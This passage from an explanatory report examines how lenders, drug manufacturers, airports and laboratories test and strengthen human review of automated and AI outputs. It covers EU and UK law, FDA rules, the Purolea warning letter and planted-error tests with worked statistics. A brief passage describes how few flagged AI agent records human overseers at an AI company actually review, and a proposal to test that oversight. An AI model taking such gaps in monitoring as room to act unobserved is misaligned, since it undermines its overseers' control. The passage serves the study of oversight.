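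Neither article requires a person to approve each credit score. Oversight must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and how a lender uses it, so close monitoring may sometimes be enough. The Act requires separate verification by at least two people only when AI is used to identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, and there are exceptions even then.

The duty covers several of the failures described earlier. A screen without a reject button would breach it, and so would a manager's ban on overruling the system, because the reviewer would lack authority. The wording on automation bias is weaker, because the Pakistani trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that making people aware of the problem is unlikely to be enough.

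Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Lenders can find the current date in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, as older summaries still give the 2026 date. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

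### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on *profiling* (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as whether they will repay a loan). The government can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

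The new law lets companies make most significant decisions without human involvement and without relying on one of the three EU exceptions, although tight restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender therefore has less to gain than an EU lender from pretending that a person was involved, because it can often lawfully automate the decision if it provides these safeguards.

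British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU. The instruction to consider profiling supports a conclusion similar to the one in SCHUFA. A loan officer who has only a score to go on can add little to the decision.

The test applies to each decision, so average review time can mislead. One of the hiring managers the ICO described might spend half an hour on each of the 20 best applicants and no time on the other 180. The average of three minutes per applicant would look respectable, but the software would in effect have rejected 180 people without any human involvement. A lender has the same problem if it examines borderline applications carefully but confirms the lowest-scoring ones in bulk.

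## How drug regulators treat approval of automated outputs

Drug manufacturers have less freedom than lenders to decide who reviews an automated output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires each manufacturer to have a *quality unit*, the people legally responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, specifications and batches. Most of these rules date from 1978, long before AI systems could write drug specifications, but they apply however a company produces a specification.

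### What the quality unit approves

The FDA's manufacturing rules (21 CFR 211.22) give the quality unit the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. Paragraph (c) makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A specification lists the tests that a drug must pass and the limits for each, such as 95 to 105 milligrams of the active ingredient in a tablet.

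A wrong specification can do more damage than a wrong payment because it applies to every batch. If an AI system sets the upper limit for a 100-milligram tablet at 150 milligrams and the quality unit approves it, the laboratory will pass tablets with up to 50% too much of the drug, and its records will show no failures.

The quality unit must also review each batch's production records before release. Under section 211.192, it checks that staff followed the approved procedures, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. If a batch should yield between 97,000 and 101,000 tablets and the record shows 94,200, the company has to find out whether the missing tablets were thrown away, ended up in another product's bottles or went missing for some other reason. Signing the record without an explanation would break the rule even if every tablet in the batch was sound.

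The rules let a company designate any person or department as its quality unit, so the unit can consist of one person. Anyone in the unit must have suitable education, training and experience, including training in the manufacturing rules. But the rules set no minimum time for a review and don't require a company to measure how many errors its quality unit catches.

### What an electronic signature has to state

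Many manufacturers keep these records on computers, and a separate set of FDA rules, 21 CFR Part 11, governs how people sign them. A signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The software must link the signature to the record so that nobody can move the signature to another record. Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may use it.

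The stated meaning is probably the most useful of these details because it leaves much less room to dispute what a signature implies. The judge in the Bock case had to work that out for a lawyer's signature. Someone who signs a batch record and marks the signature "review" without reading the record has made a specific false statement.

An electronic signature needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password, unless the system identifies people by a fingerprint or other biometric. The signer must enter all of them for the first signature in an uninterrupted session and at least one for each signature after that. A manager who signs 50 batch records in one session may therefore type a password 50 times. The password entries are good evidence of who signed, but they do little to show that the manager read the records.

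Part 11 has no separate category for text drafted by an AI system. The person who signs as its author takes responsibility for it, but a later reviewer may assume that an experienced colleague chose every limit in it. A company can avoid this by recording which model wrote the draft as well as who signed it.

### When a machine can replace one of two checks

Drug factories have long had their own version of maker-checker. For example, one worker weighs an ingredient and another checks the weight. Since 2008, section 211.68(c) has allowed automated equipment to do the first worker's job, as long as one person checks that the equipment did it properly. The exception covers the weighing and adding of ingredients, calculations of batch yield, and records of cleaning and significant production steps.

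The FDA described the 2008 change as a clarification of its existing policy. In the explanation that Chromatography Online quotes, the agency adds that the equipment's operator may also be the person who verifies it. The verifier therefore need not be independent of the work.

The company must meet conditions to use this exception. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* requires it to routinely calibrate, inspect or check the equipment under a written programme and keep records of the results. Someone must also check a computer system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, and the amount of checking should depend on how complex and reliable the system is. A company can therefore check a reliable system less often, but only if it knows how reliable the system is. Lijo's simulated reviewers let many more errors through when they believed an inflated accuracy figure.

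Suppose a batch needs 12.0 kilograms of an ingredient. An automated scale weighs it out, and a worker confirms that the scale was in calibration and recorded the right amount. This division of work is sensible because a good scale is better at weighing than a tired person. But if the recipe mistakenly lists 1.20 kilograms, the scale will weigh out that amount and the worker will correctly confirm it.

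The exception does not cover work that requires judgement about a record. Laboratories, for instance, need a second person to review test records for accuracy, completeness and compliance with standards. According to an explanation quoted by R&D World, the FDA declined to include that review in section 211.68(c) because the second person is not verifying that a machine performed an operation.

For the same reason, the exception does not cover AI-written recipes. A *master production record* is the recipe and instructions that staff follow for every batch of a drug. Section 211.186 requires one person to prepare and sign it and a second person to independently check and sign it. An AI system can draft the record, but the company still needs both people. Section 211.68(b) also requires controls to ensure that only authorised personnel change master records, so a company would find it very hard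 to defend letting an AI agent edit them by itself.

### Purolea's AI-written procedures

Purolea Cosmetics Lab of Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic products, including two labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators visited in October 2025, the company told them it had used AI agents to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records in order to comply with FDA requirements.

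On 2 April 2026, the FDA sent the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab a warning letter (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). In it, the FDA allows companies to use AI to help write manufacturing documents, but they must review the results to ensure that they are accurate and "actually compliant" with the manufacturing rules. Purolea had not done so, which the FDA treated as a breach of section 211.22(c), which covers the approval of procedures and specifications. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) also did not read the letter as opposition to AI.

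The investigators also found that Purolea had sold its products without *process validation*, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces a drug that meets its specification. When they pointed this out, the owner reported having been unaware of the requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. Before it restarts, it must notify the FDA and fix all the violations. An authorised human representative of its quality unit must then review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent that the company uses for work under the manufacturing rules. The FDA also advised the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation and judge whether the corrections had worked.

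The condition about AI covers a finished specification and apparently also a recommendation in a chat window, such as advice that a particular test is unnecessary. A company that asks an AI agent 40 such questions a day would have to keep the answers and have someone approve them before acting on them.

Even so, this condition would not have exposed the missing process validation, because the AI agent gave no advice on the subject for anyone to clear. The consultant's audit is a better remedy, because an auditor can start from the legal requirements and look for whatever the company lacks.

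### A reviewer who doesn't know the rule

In the Purolea case, the FDA found that nobody had properly reviewed the documents, so the case is not evidence of how well reviewers perform. The letter does not identify a wrong figure in any of the AI-written specifications or report that a customer came to harm. It is the agency's own account, and no court has tested it.

The investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened straight from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not adequately tested its ingredients. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Quality Digest therefore argues that Purolea had no functioning quality unit for AI to support, and that the findings about AI are "downstream" of that. This is mostly right, since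 a company that wrote the same documents by hand would have received nearly the same letter. But the AI agent may have made matters worse, because its official-looking documents gave the owner a reason to think that the company complied.

A careful review by the same owner would probably not have helped much. Someone who has never heard of process validation can read every page of an AI-written procedure, correct a few typos and sign it in good faith without noticing that validation is missing. Such a review would come closer to meeting the wording of section 211.22(c) than no review at all, but the products would still ship without validation. The EduPanel experts who accepted the wrong account of cell division had the same problem.

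A small manufacturer can guard against this with fairly little effort. Before reading an AI-drafted set of procedures, the reviewer could go through Part 211 section by section and write down which document should meet each requirement. Even a reviewer who had never heard of process validation could then see an empty line next to section 211.100, which the FDA cited on that subject. The reviewer would still need to know enough to judge whether the other documents were adequate.

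### Opioid orders that staff released anyway

Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio drug wholesaler, had an approval step and staff to run it. American wholesalers of controlled drugs such as oxycodone must have a system that identifies suspicious orders, which include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern. They must report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and can ship one only if they investigate it and conclude that the drugs are unlikely to reach the illegal market.

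Masters used software that compared each order with the pharmacy's previous ones and held those that stood out. Staff then had to investigate, for example by asking the pharmacy to explain the order. The DEA found that staff released held orders without resolving the suspicion. They sometimes obtained no explanation and sometimes accepted one that did not account for the order. Staff also reduced or deleted held orders without reporting them.

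In 2015, the DEA revoked Masters Pharmaceutical's registration to distribute controlled drugs. Masters argued that the agency had imposed new duties without following the proper rulemaking procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017) and upheld the revocation.

The software's criteria closely followed the regulation's description of a suspicious order, so an order it held was legally suspicious until someone resolved the suspicion. Pressing "release" was not enough to do that. A pharmacy may have a good reason to order twice as much oxycodone as usual, such as the closure of a nearby competitor. Once the wholesaler has checked that reason, it can ship the order and show an inspector why it did so.

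A wholesaler that installs such software needs enough staff to investigate every order it holds, just as Interactive Brokers needed enough analysts to review its surveillance reports. Loosening the criteria so that staff can keep up is risky, because an order that no longer triggers a hold may still meet the legal description.

The two cases call for different remedies. Purolea needed someone who knew the rules to read its documents. At Masters, the software had already flagged the right orders, so more sensitive screening would mainly have given staff more holds to release. The software would have been more useful if it had blocked each release until staff recorded the pharmacy's explanation and how they had verified it. Staff could still enter meaningless explanations, but a manager who read ten entries a week would soon notice.

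### The person who certifies each European batch

European law makes a named individual responsible for the final approval of each batch of medicine. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must have at least one *qualified person*, who certifies in a register that each batch complies with the law and the terms of the medicine's authorisation. The post normally requires a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine or chemistry and practical experience in drug manufacturing. National authorities may suspend a qualified person once they start proceedings against that person for neglecting these duties.

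No single person could repeat all the work behind a batch. One factory may make the active ingredient, a second the tablets and a third the packs, while a contract laboratory does the tests. Annex 16 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice therefore lets the qualified person delegate many checks to trained staff or outside companies and rely on the manufacturer's quality system. Other qualified persons can confirm the stages carried out at their own sites. The qualified person can also rely on outside auditors' reports about a site, provided somebody has properly assessed and approved them.

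The qualified person should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded, and needs detailed knowledge of the steps they take responsibility for. They must personally make sure that the company's licence permits the certification and that the register records it. If a batch unexpectedly departs from its approved process, someone must assess the effect on quality before the qualified person can certify it.

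The arrangement is a compromise between the positions of European bank supervisors and data protection law. A qualified person signs for every batch, but the signature mainly certifies that a well-understood process worked. It is only as reliable as that person's reasons for trusting the process. A qualified person who certifies 20 batches a day from a one-page summary may be doing the job well if they know how staff compile the summary, have seen past deviations appear in it and can open the full record. Without that knowledge, they would be rubber-stamping even if they spent longer on each page.

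Annex 16 took effect in 2016 and does not discuss AI-written summaries. A language model that summarizes a 300-page batch record may leave out a temperature alarm, so the company would need to measure how often that happens before the qualified person could reasonably rely on the summaries.

The legal basis is about to change because the European Parliament has approved new medicines rules, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the conditions for becoming a qualified person move to an annex of the new directive but bring no real relief for companies. It also notes that the legislation does not explicitly address good manufacturing practice, so most of the detail on approving batches will still come from the guide and its annexes.

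### Europe's draft rules on AI in drug manufacturing

Annex 22, a proposed addition to the same guide, is the European text that deals most directly with AI in drug factories. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. It was still a draft in November 2026, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari. Publication has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027, the date given in *Final Minutes* (2026), the record of a June meeting at the European Medicines Agency (EMA).

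PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* bases its rules on how much harm an error could do and on the type of model. An application is critical if it directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For critical applications, the draft accepts only models that stop learning before deployment and always give the same output for the same input. This rules out large language models and other generative AI, but an image classifier that sorts cracked vials from sound ones could qualify.

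| Type of use | Does the draft accept it? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, with a fixed and fully tested model | Yes | Approve the tests and monitor the model's performance |
| Critical, with a fixed but less tested model that advises a person | Yes | Also keep records of the human review, which may have to cover every output |
| Critical, with a model that keeps learning or gives variable answers | No | Human review does not make it acceptable |
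| Not critical, with generative AI | Yes | Qualified, trained staff take responsibility for checking that outputs suit their purpose |

The European draft is stricter than the FDA's position in the Purolea letter. A drug specification directly affects product quality, so asking a language model to write one would probably be a critical use under the draft, even if an expert reviewed every line. The FDA would allow it if the quality unit reviewed and cleared the result. The European caution is consistent with experiments in which reviewers missed most of the errors in AI-written text. But an American specification must also go through process validation and batch testing, which can expose some mistakes that reviewers miss. Forbidding a useful AI-written first draft would be a pity if the company has good ways of testing it.

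Under the second row of the table, a company can test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then control that person's work too. The description of the model's intended use must set out the person's responsibility, and the company must monitor their training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Someone may have to review or test every output, depending on the risk and how well the company has tested the model. Pharmaceutical Online considers controlling the person's work the harder part, because most teams have much more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

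Another clause would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors now catch 70% of cracked vials, the model would have to catch at least 70%. Companies would therefore have to measure how well their inspectors perform before they could set the target. The condition would be easier to meet at companies with poor inspectors.

Even a consistent reviewer can miss some errors. Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of *deviations*, incidents in which production departs from the rules. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved it. Months later, a comparison between sites showed that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had learned from a factory that makes sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them and scored the incidents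 too low.

Suppose that the site reported 20 incidents a month and that 10% of them deserved a high rating. One "medium" rating would give a reviewer no reason for suspicion. But if the tool were rating incidents correctly, the chance of seeing no high ratings among the 60 incidents reported over three months would be about 0.2%. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. The draft annex similarly suggests testing models separately on subgroups, such as different sites, and checking regularly that they still receive the kind of data they were tested on.

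Regulators may not keep the ban on generative AI in critical uses. Industry associations asked for a more flexible approach at a meeting in February, according to EMA (2026). Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector whose team is revising the annex, described three options in a talk summarised by McGhee (2026) in *Innovation and Regulation*. Regulators could keep the ban, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical safeguards. Alstrup had doubts about human review, because reviewers become less vigilant when the output is usually right. The draft still relies on it for less critical uses, and the drafting group had not worked out how to make it effective at scale.

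EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* records that the agency asked AI experts at a workshop in the summer of 2026 how much human oversight is still necessary when software safeguards are in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. A manufacturer that plans to use a language model should read the final annex before investing much in a review process, because regulators may or may not accept human oversight and safeguards as sufficient for critical decisions.

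### Inspectors who must prove what they can see

Workers who inspect and approve injectable drugs in factories already have to show how well they detect defects. Before the drugs are sold, people or machines check every vial or syringe for cracks, bad seals and particles such as glass or fibres. In a standard manual method in the United States, an inspector looks at each container for about five seconds against a black background and five against a white one. At that rate, inspecting 10,000 vials takes nearly 28 hours.

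EU rules for sterile medicines require inspectors who check containers by eye to requalify at least once a year. In the test, they examine containers from the manufacturer's library of known defects, wearing glasses if they normally do. The test has to account for difficult conditions such as fatigue or a fast production line. During ordinary work, inspectors should have frequent breaks and few distractions.

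Nobody expects an inspector to find every defect, so a fair test needs defects of known difficulty. A method developed by the engineer Julius Knapp measures that difficulty by having several inspectors examine the same containers repeatedly without knowing which are defective. If ten people each look at a vial three times and reject it on 24 of the 30 occasions, the vial's detection rate is 80%. Under this method, a good inspection should remove containers that people reject at least 70% of the time. The company can then judge a new inspector or machine against these rates.

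The United States Pharmacopeia, which publishes quality standards for medicines, gives typical detection rates for a single particle in a 10-millilitre vial of clear solution. The last column applies these rates to a batch in which 20 vials contain a particle.

| Diameter of particle | Chance that an inspector sees it | Contaminated vials released out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 mm | Just above 0% | Nearly all |
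| 0.10 mm | About 40% | 12 |
| 0.15 mm | About 70% | 6 |
| 0.20 mm | More than 90% | Fewer than 2 |

A single catch rate for "particles" would be almost meaningless here, because doubling the diameter from 0.10 to 0.20 millimetres cuts misses from 12 to fewer than 2. A single rate for document errors would probably be almost meaningless too, because a reviewer might notice every missing page and hardly any wrong decimal points. A company should therefore find out how many errors of each kind its reviewers catch.

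The test is also easier than the job in that inspectors know the set contains defects, whereas a real batch may have only one or two defective vials in a thousand, which are easier to miss. Companies therefore usually inspect a random sample again after the main inspection. This can reveal that an inspection went badly wrong, but it is likely to miss rare defects. If 6 of 10,000 vials still contain a particle, a sample of 200 has only about an 11% chance of including at least one of them.

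The EU's rules for sterile medicines set a similar test for machines. Automated inspection must detect known defects at least as well as manual inspection, and staff must test the equipment with defective samples before start-up and at intervals during each batch. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* suggests that the principles behind visual inspection can also apply to AI systems whose output varies. Human inspectors may reject a vial on one look and pass it on the next, and companies have long managed this inconsistency by measuring it.

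A quality unit that approves AI-written specifications faces no comparable test. A company can appoint an approver who has never caught a wrong limit in a specification, and its records will not show this. Part of the reason is that test cases are harder to collect. A manufacturer can show the same cracked vial to every new inspector for years, but a wrong specification is wrong only for a particular drug and process, and experts may disagree about whether it is wrong. Old drafts with errors that were later corrected would be a reasonable starting point.

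## Testing an approval step and acting on the result

Airports test security officers much as drug factories test vial inspectors, but do so all year during ordinary work. Software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. An organisation can test an approval step in the same way by planting errors in the queue and counting how many the approvers catch.

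Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Software added these fake threats to 2.9% of the bag images. An officer who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the officer examined the image again without the projection, in case it had covered a real threat.

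The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items nearly 1,200 times. Officers who found more of the projected threats also found more of the real items, so the projections are a useful measure. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected threats. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing results over time than for estimating the true catch rate, which they probably overstate.

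The method has spread beyond airports. The ICO's audit guidance, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratories. The report proposes similar tests for staff who oversee AI agents at leading AI companies, none of which has published such a test.

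### Running the test

1. **Collect real errors.** Supplier complaints, audits and corrected invoices are good sources. They contain only errors that somebody found, so the company should add some that could easily have gone unnoticed, such as a missing credit note. Two people outside the test should confirm that each item is wrong and that an approver could discover this from the available records.
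2. **Plant them at a realistic rate.** In the payment example, three plants a day would raise the error rate only from 2% to 2.3%, and would add up to 60 in 20 working days.
3. **Hide which items are plants.** Approvers can know that the test exists, as airport officers do. Each plant needs an ordinary supplier, a payment history and the usual paperwork.
4. **Make sure that no plant can take effect.** After the clerk presses "approve", the software should withhold the payment by consulting a list that the clerk cannot see. Someone should try this out with a harmless item before the test and after every software update. Someone must also step in when a clerk stops a plant, before the clerk telephones a real supplier about it.
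5. **Record catches, false alarms and time.** The log should show which documents the clerk opened. Someone then has to check which of the real payments that the clerk stopped were false alarms.

Hiding test cases among real ones takes work, but a crime laboratory in Houston has shown that it is possible. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the laboratory's quality staff studied how real evidence reached each section, then submitted 973 invented cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

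Planting test errors at a realistic rate is impractical when the real errors are very rare. If fraudsters alter a bank account once in 10,000 payments, planting 60 such cases at that rate would take 600 working days. The company has to plant them more often, as airports do, and people catch more of the errors they see often. The measured catch rate will therefore be too high, so a poor score is more informative than a good one.

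The company also has to decide where to insert the planted errors. An altered payment placed directly in the clerk's queue tests only the clerk, while a false invoice sent in at the start also tests whether the software flags it and whether anyone sees it. Pistillo and colleagues favour testing the whole chain, because people see so little of what AI agents do. At the AI company Anthropic, for example, monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50.

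### What 60 planted errors can establish

Suppose that clerks catch 41 of the 60 planted errors, or 68%. Another 60 might have produced a somewhat different result, so the company needs a range as well as a percentage. A standard formula for a 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share caught (0.683), *n* is the number of planted errors (60) and *z* is 1.96. The interval runs from about 56% to 79%. If the planted errors are typical of the company's real errors, between 4 and 9 of each day's 20 wrong payments go out.

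A manager who had claimed a catch rate of 95% would be wrong. At that rate, clerks should have missed about 3 of the 60 planted errors, but they missed 19, and the chance of missing that many or more is less than one in a billion. The manager could still argue that the planted errors were much harder to catch than real ones, so people outside the test should check them beforehand.

Ten plants are too few:

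| Plants caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Wrong payments released out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% | 2–12 |
| 41 of 60 | 68% | 56–79% | 4–9 |
| 164 of 240 | 68% | 62–74% | 5–8 |

After a test with ten planted errors, the company would not know whether it was releasing 2 wrong payments a day or 12. Even catching all ten would be weak evidence, because a clerk who catches 80% of errors has an 11% chance of doing so. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many planted errors.

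As with the particles in vials, a single catch rate can hide large differences. Suppose the 60 plants consisted of three equal groups, in line with the company's past errors:

| Kind of error | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Wrong amount | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Wrong bank account | 7 of 20 | 18–57% |

The intervals are wide, but clerks are clearly worse at spotting a wrong bank account than a duplicate invoice. This difference is more useful to the company than the 68%, because it gives the company a specific weakness to fix.

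### Checking a sample of approved payments

A company can also estimate its escaped errors without planting any, by having someone else re-examine a random sample of the payments that clerks approved, with more time and better evidence. Lijo recommends that such an audit be blind. The auditor should therefore also receive some payments that clerks stopped, so that they cannot assume every payment was approved.

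In the payment example, clerks approve about 18,800 payments in 20 working days. Suppose an auditor examines 600 of them and finds 4 errors, or 0.67%. That suggests about 125 escaped errors in total. If the clerks correctly stopped 272 wrong payments in the same period, the company can also estimate their catch rate:

catch rate = correct stops ÷ (correct stops + escaped errors) = 272 ÷ (272 + 125) = 69%

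The 95% interval for this estimate is about 46% to 85%, much wider than the interval from the test with 60 planted errors. Auditing 600 payments at ten minutes each would take 100 hours. Matching the precision of the planted test would take about 1,800 payments and 300 hours, because most of the payments checked would turn out to be correct.

If an audit of 100 payments finds no errors, Lijo's rule for clean audits implies only that the error rate is probably below 3%. The rate in the example was already 2% before review, so the clerks might be catching no errors at all.

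Sampling uses real errors in their natural proportions, so the company doesn't have to guess how difficult to make planted errors. However, it finds an error only after the money has gone, and the auditor may miss the same errors as the clerk. It is sensible to use both methods. If clerks catch nearly every planted error but the audit keeps finding real errors they missed, the planted errors are probably too easy.

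CMS, the US agency that runs the public health insurer Medicare, samples on a much larger scale. In each reporting period, an independent contractor reviews about 37,500 randomly chosen claims from Medicare's traditional programme. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55% of the total for the 2025 financial year, or $28.83 billion. The rate was 3.15% for hospital inpatient care and 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. CMS says an earlier programme sampled only about 6,000 claims, enough for a national rate but not for breakdowns of this kind.

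CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that an improper payment can be too high, too low or impossible to verify from the documents, so these figures do not measure fraud. A company that audits its own approvals should likewise decide beforehand whether missing paperwork counts as an error.

### Hunting for plants, false alarms and trust

People tested with planted errors can learn to recognise signs that an error was planted. Airport officers have reported spotting some threats projected into X-ray images because they looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 officers on images from a large airport and found visible flaws in about one image in six, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that without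 such misalignments officers would have missed 12.8% of the projected threats instead of 11.7%, so the flaws inflated detection rates only slightly.

The flaws appeared in about 7% of images of packed bags and about 45% of images of loose items in a tray. Similarly, a planted payment is probably less conspicuous in a thick supplier file than in a new, nearly empty one.

Familiarity with the test items is harder to rule out. The officers whom Buser and colleagues studied caught more projected threats as the years passed, either because they had improved or because they had seen the same pictures before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest pictures once the average catch rate approaches 90%. Members of a payments team can tell each other about a planted test item, so a company should use each one only once.

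Feedback can also mislead reviewers. An officer who learns that a suspicious object is not a projected test image may conclude that the bag is safe. Similarly, a clerk who stops a payment and learns that it is not a test might release it without finishing the check. The message should tell the clerk that the payment is real and that the suspicion still needs to be investigated.

Clerks who expect plants may also stop more correct payments. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates in a standard measure of how well people tell wrong items from correct ones:

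*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

In this formula, *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A clerk with a catch rate of 68% and a false alarm rate of 5% has a *d*′ of 2.1. If the clerk becomes nervous and these rates rise to 80% and 25%, *d*′ falls to 1.5. The clerk now catches more errors but is worse at telling them from correct payments, and holds up 245 correct payments a day instead of 49. With 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of *d*′ is about 0.25, so small changes may be due to chance.

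Staff may resent a test that tricks them, especially if managers use it to punish people. The results are also a poor basis for punishment. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per officer roughly showed who was better at the job. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need more reliable scores, which required an average of 214 projected threats per officer. Sixty planted items shared among five clerks give only 12 per clerk, far below either figure.

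The company can avoid much of this resentment by announcing the test in advance, reporting results for the whole team and reviewing the missed test errors with the clerks. The clerks may be able to show that the screen hid an error.

### Choosing a remedy

If each wrong payment costs $500, a review with a 68% catch rate saves $6.80 on average and costs $3, so it is worth keeping. Even at 56%, the bottom of the interval, it would save $5.60. But the 4 to 9 wrong payments that still go out each day cost the company $2,000 to $4,500, so there is a good case for improving the step. The features shared by the planted errors that reviewers missed suggest where to start.

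| Pattern in the misses | Remedy to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Very short reviews, or more misses late in a session | Fewer items per reviewer | Needs more staff |
| A simple rule would have caught them | Hard block | Also stops unusual but correct payments |
| Different clerks miss different errors | Independent second reviewer | Both may miss the hardest errors |
| Clerks did not open the evidence, or did not notice that it was missing | Checklist that requires evidence | Clerks can fill it in mechanically |
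| Too many details for a person to compare | Automated check before the person | Clerks may come to rely on it |
| The review saves less than it costs | Limits and monitoring instead of approval | Nobody judges the individual case |

Some fields already limit how much one person reviews. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which busy airport officers began to miss more threats after ten minutes, and their performance then declined at an increasing rate. The EU allows officers to screen X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that period. In New York, rules proposed by the state's public health laboratory, Wadsworth Center (2026), would let one person screen at most 80 gynaecological slides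 in 24 hours, over a working day of at least eight hours. That allows an average of six minutes per slide. These limits help only if people use the extra time to look more carefully.

In the payment example, 13 of the 19 missed errors involved a wrong bank account. A hard block on transfers to unverified accounts could have stopped all 20 planted errors of that kind, which would have raised the total caught from 41 to 54 out of 60 without any improvement by the clerks. The block would depend on the list of verified accounts being correct.

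Before paying for a second reviewer, the company can test one on the 19 planted errors that the first reviewer missed, mixed in with ordinary payments. The combined catch rate would be 75% if the second reviewer caught 4 of them and 88% if they caught 12. The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision, a rule that the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced for firearms evidence.

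A checklist, like a comment in the approval log, should record details that somebody can verify, such as the date the supplier confirmed the account. The company can test the checklist too, by planting a payment with no such confirmation and seeing whether the clerk makes up a date.

After any of these changes, the company should repeat the test with new planted errors. Sixty are enough to confirm a large improvement, such as one from 68% to 88%. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 68% to 80%, it would need about 200 before the change and 200 after it.

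### Letting AI check first

An AI reviewer does not get tired and costs little, so it is an obvious candidate for a first check. Litvak (2026) tested several in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Litvak ran them between March and June 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

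The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Litvak's first set of errors contained fewer deletions and was too easy to show differences between the systems.

If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, about one error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but 7 in 100 did. An error that is hard for one system to catch is often hard for the others, as with human reviewers. Combining different systems still helps a great deal because they catch different errors, whereas running the same model three times found nothing new.

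Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the others were right. A clerk who received 51 comments on every payment would soon stop reading them.

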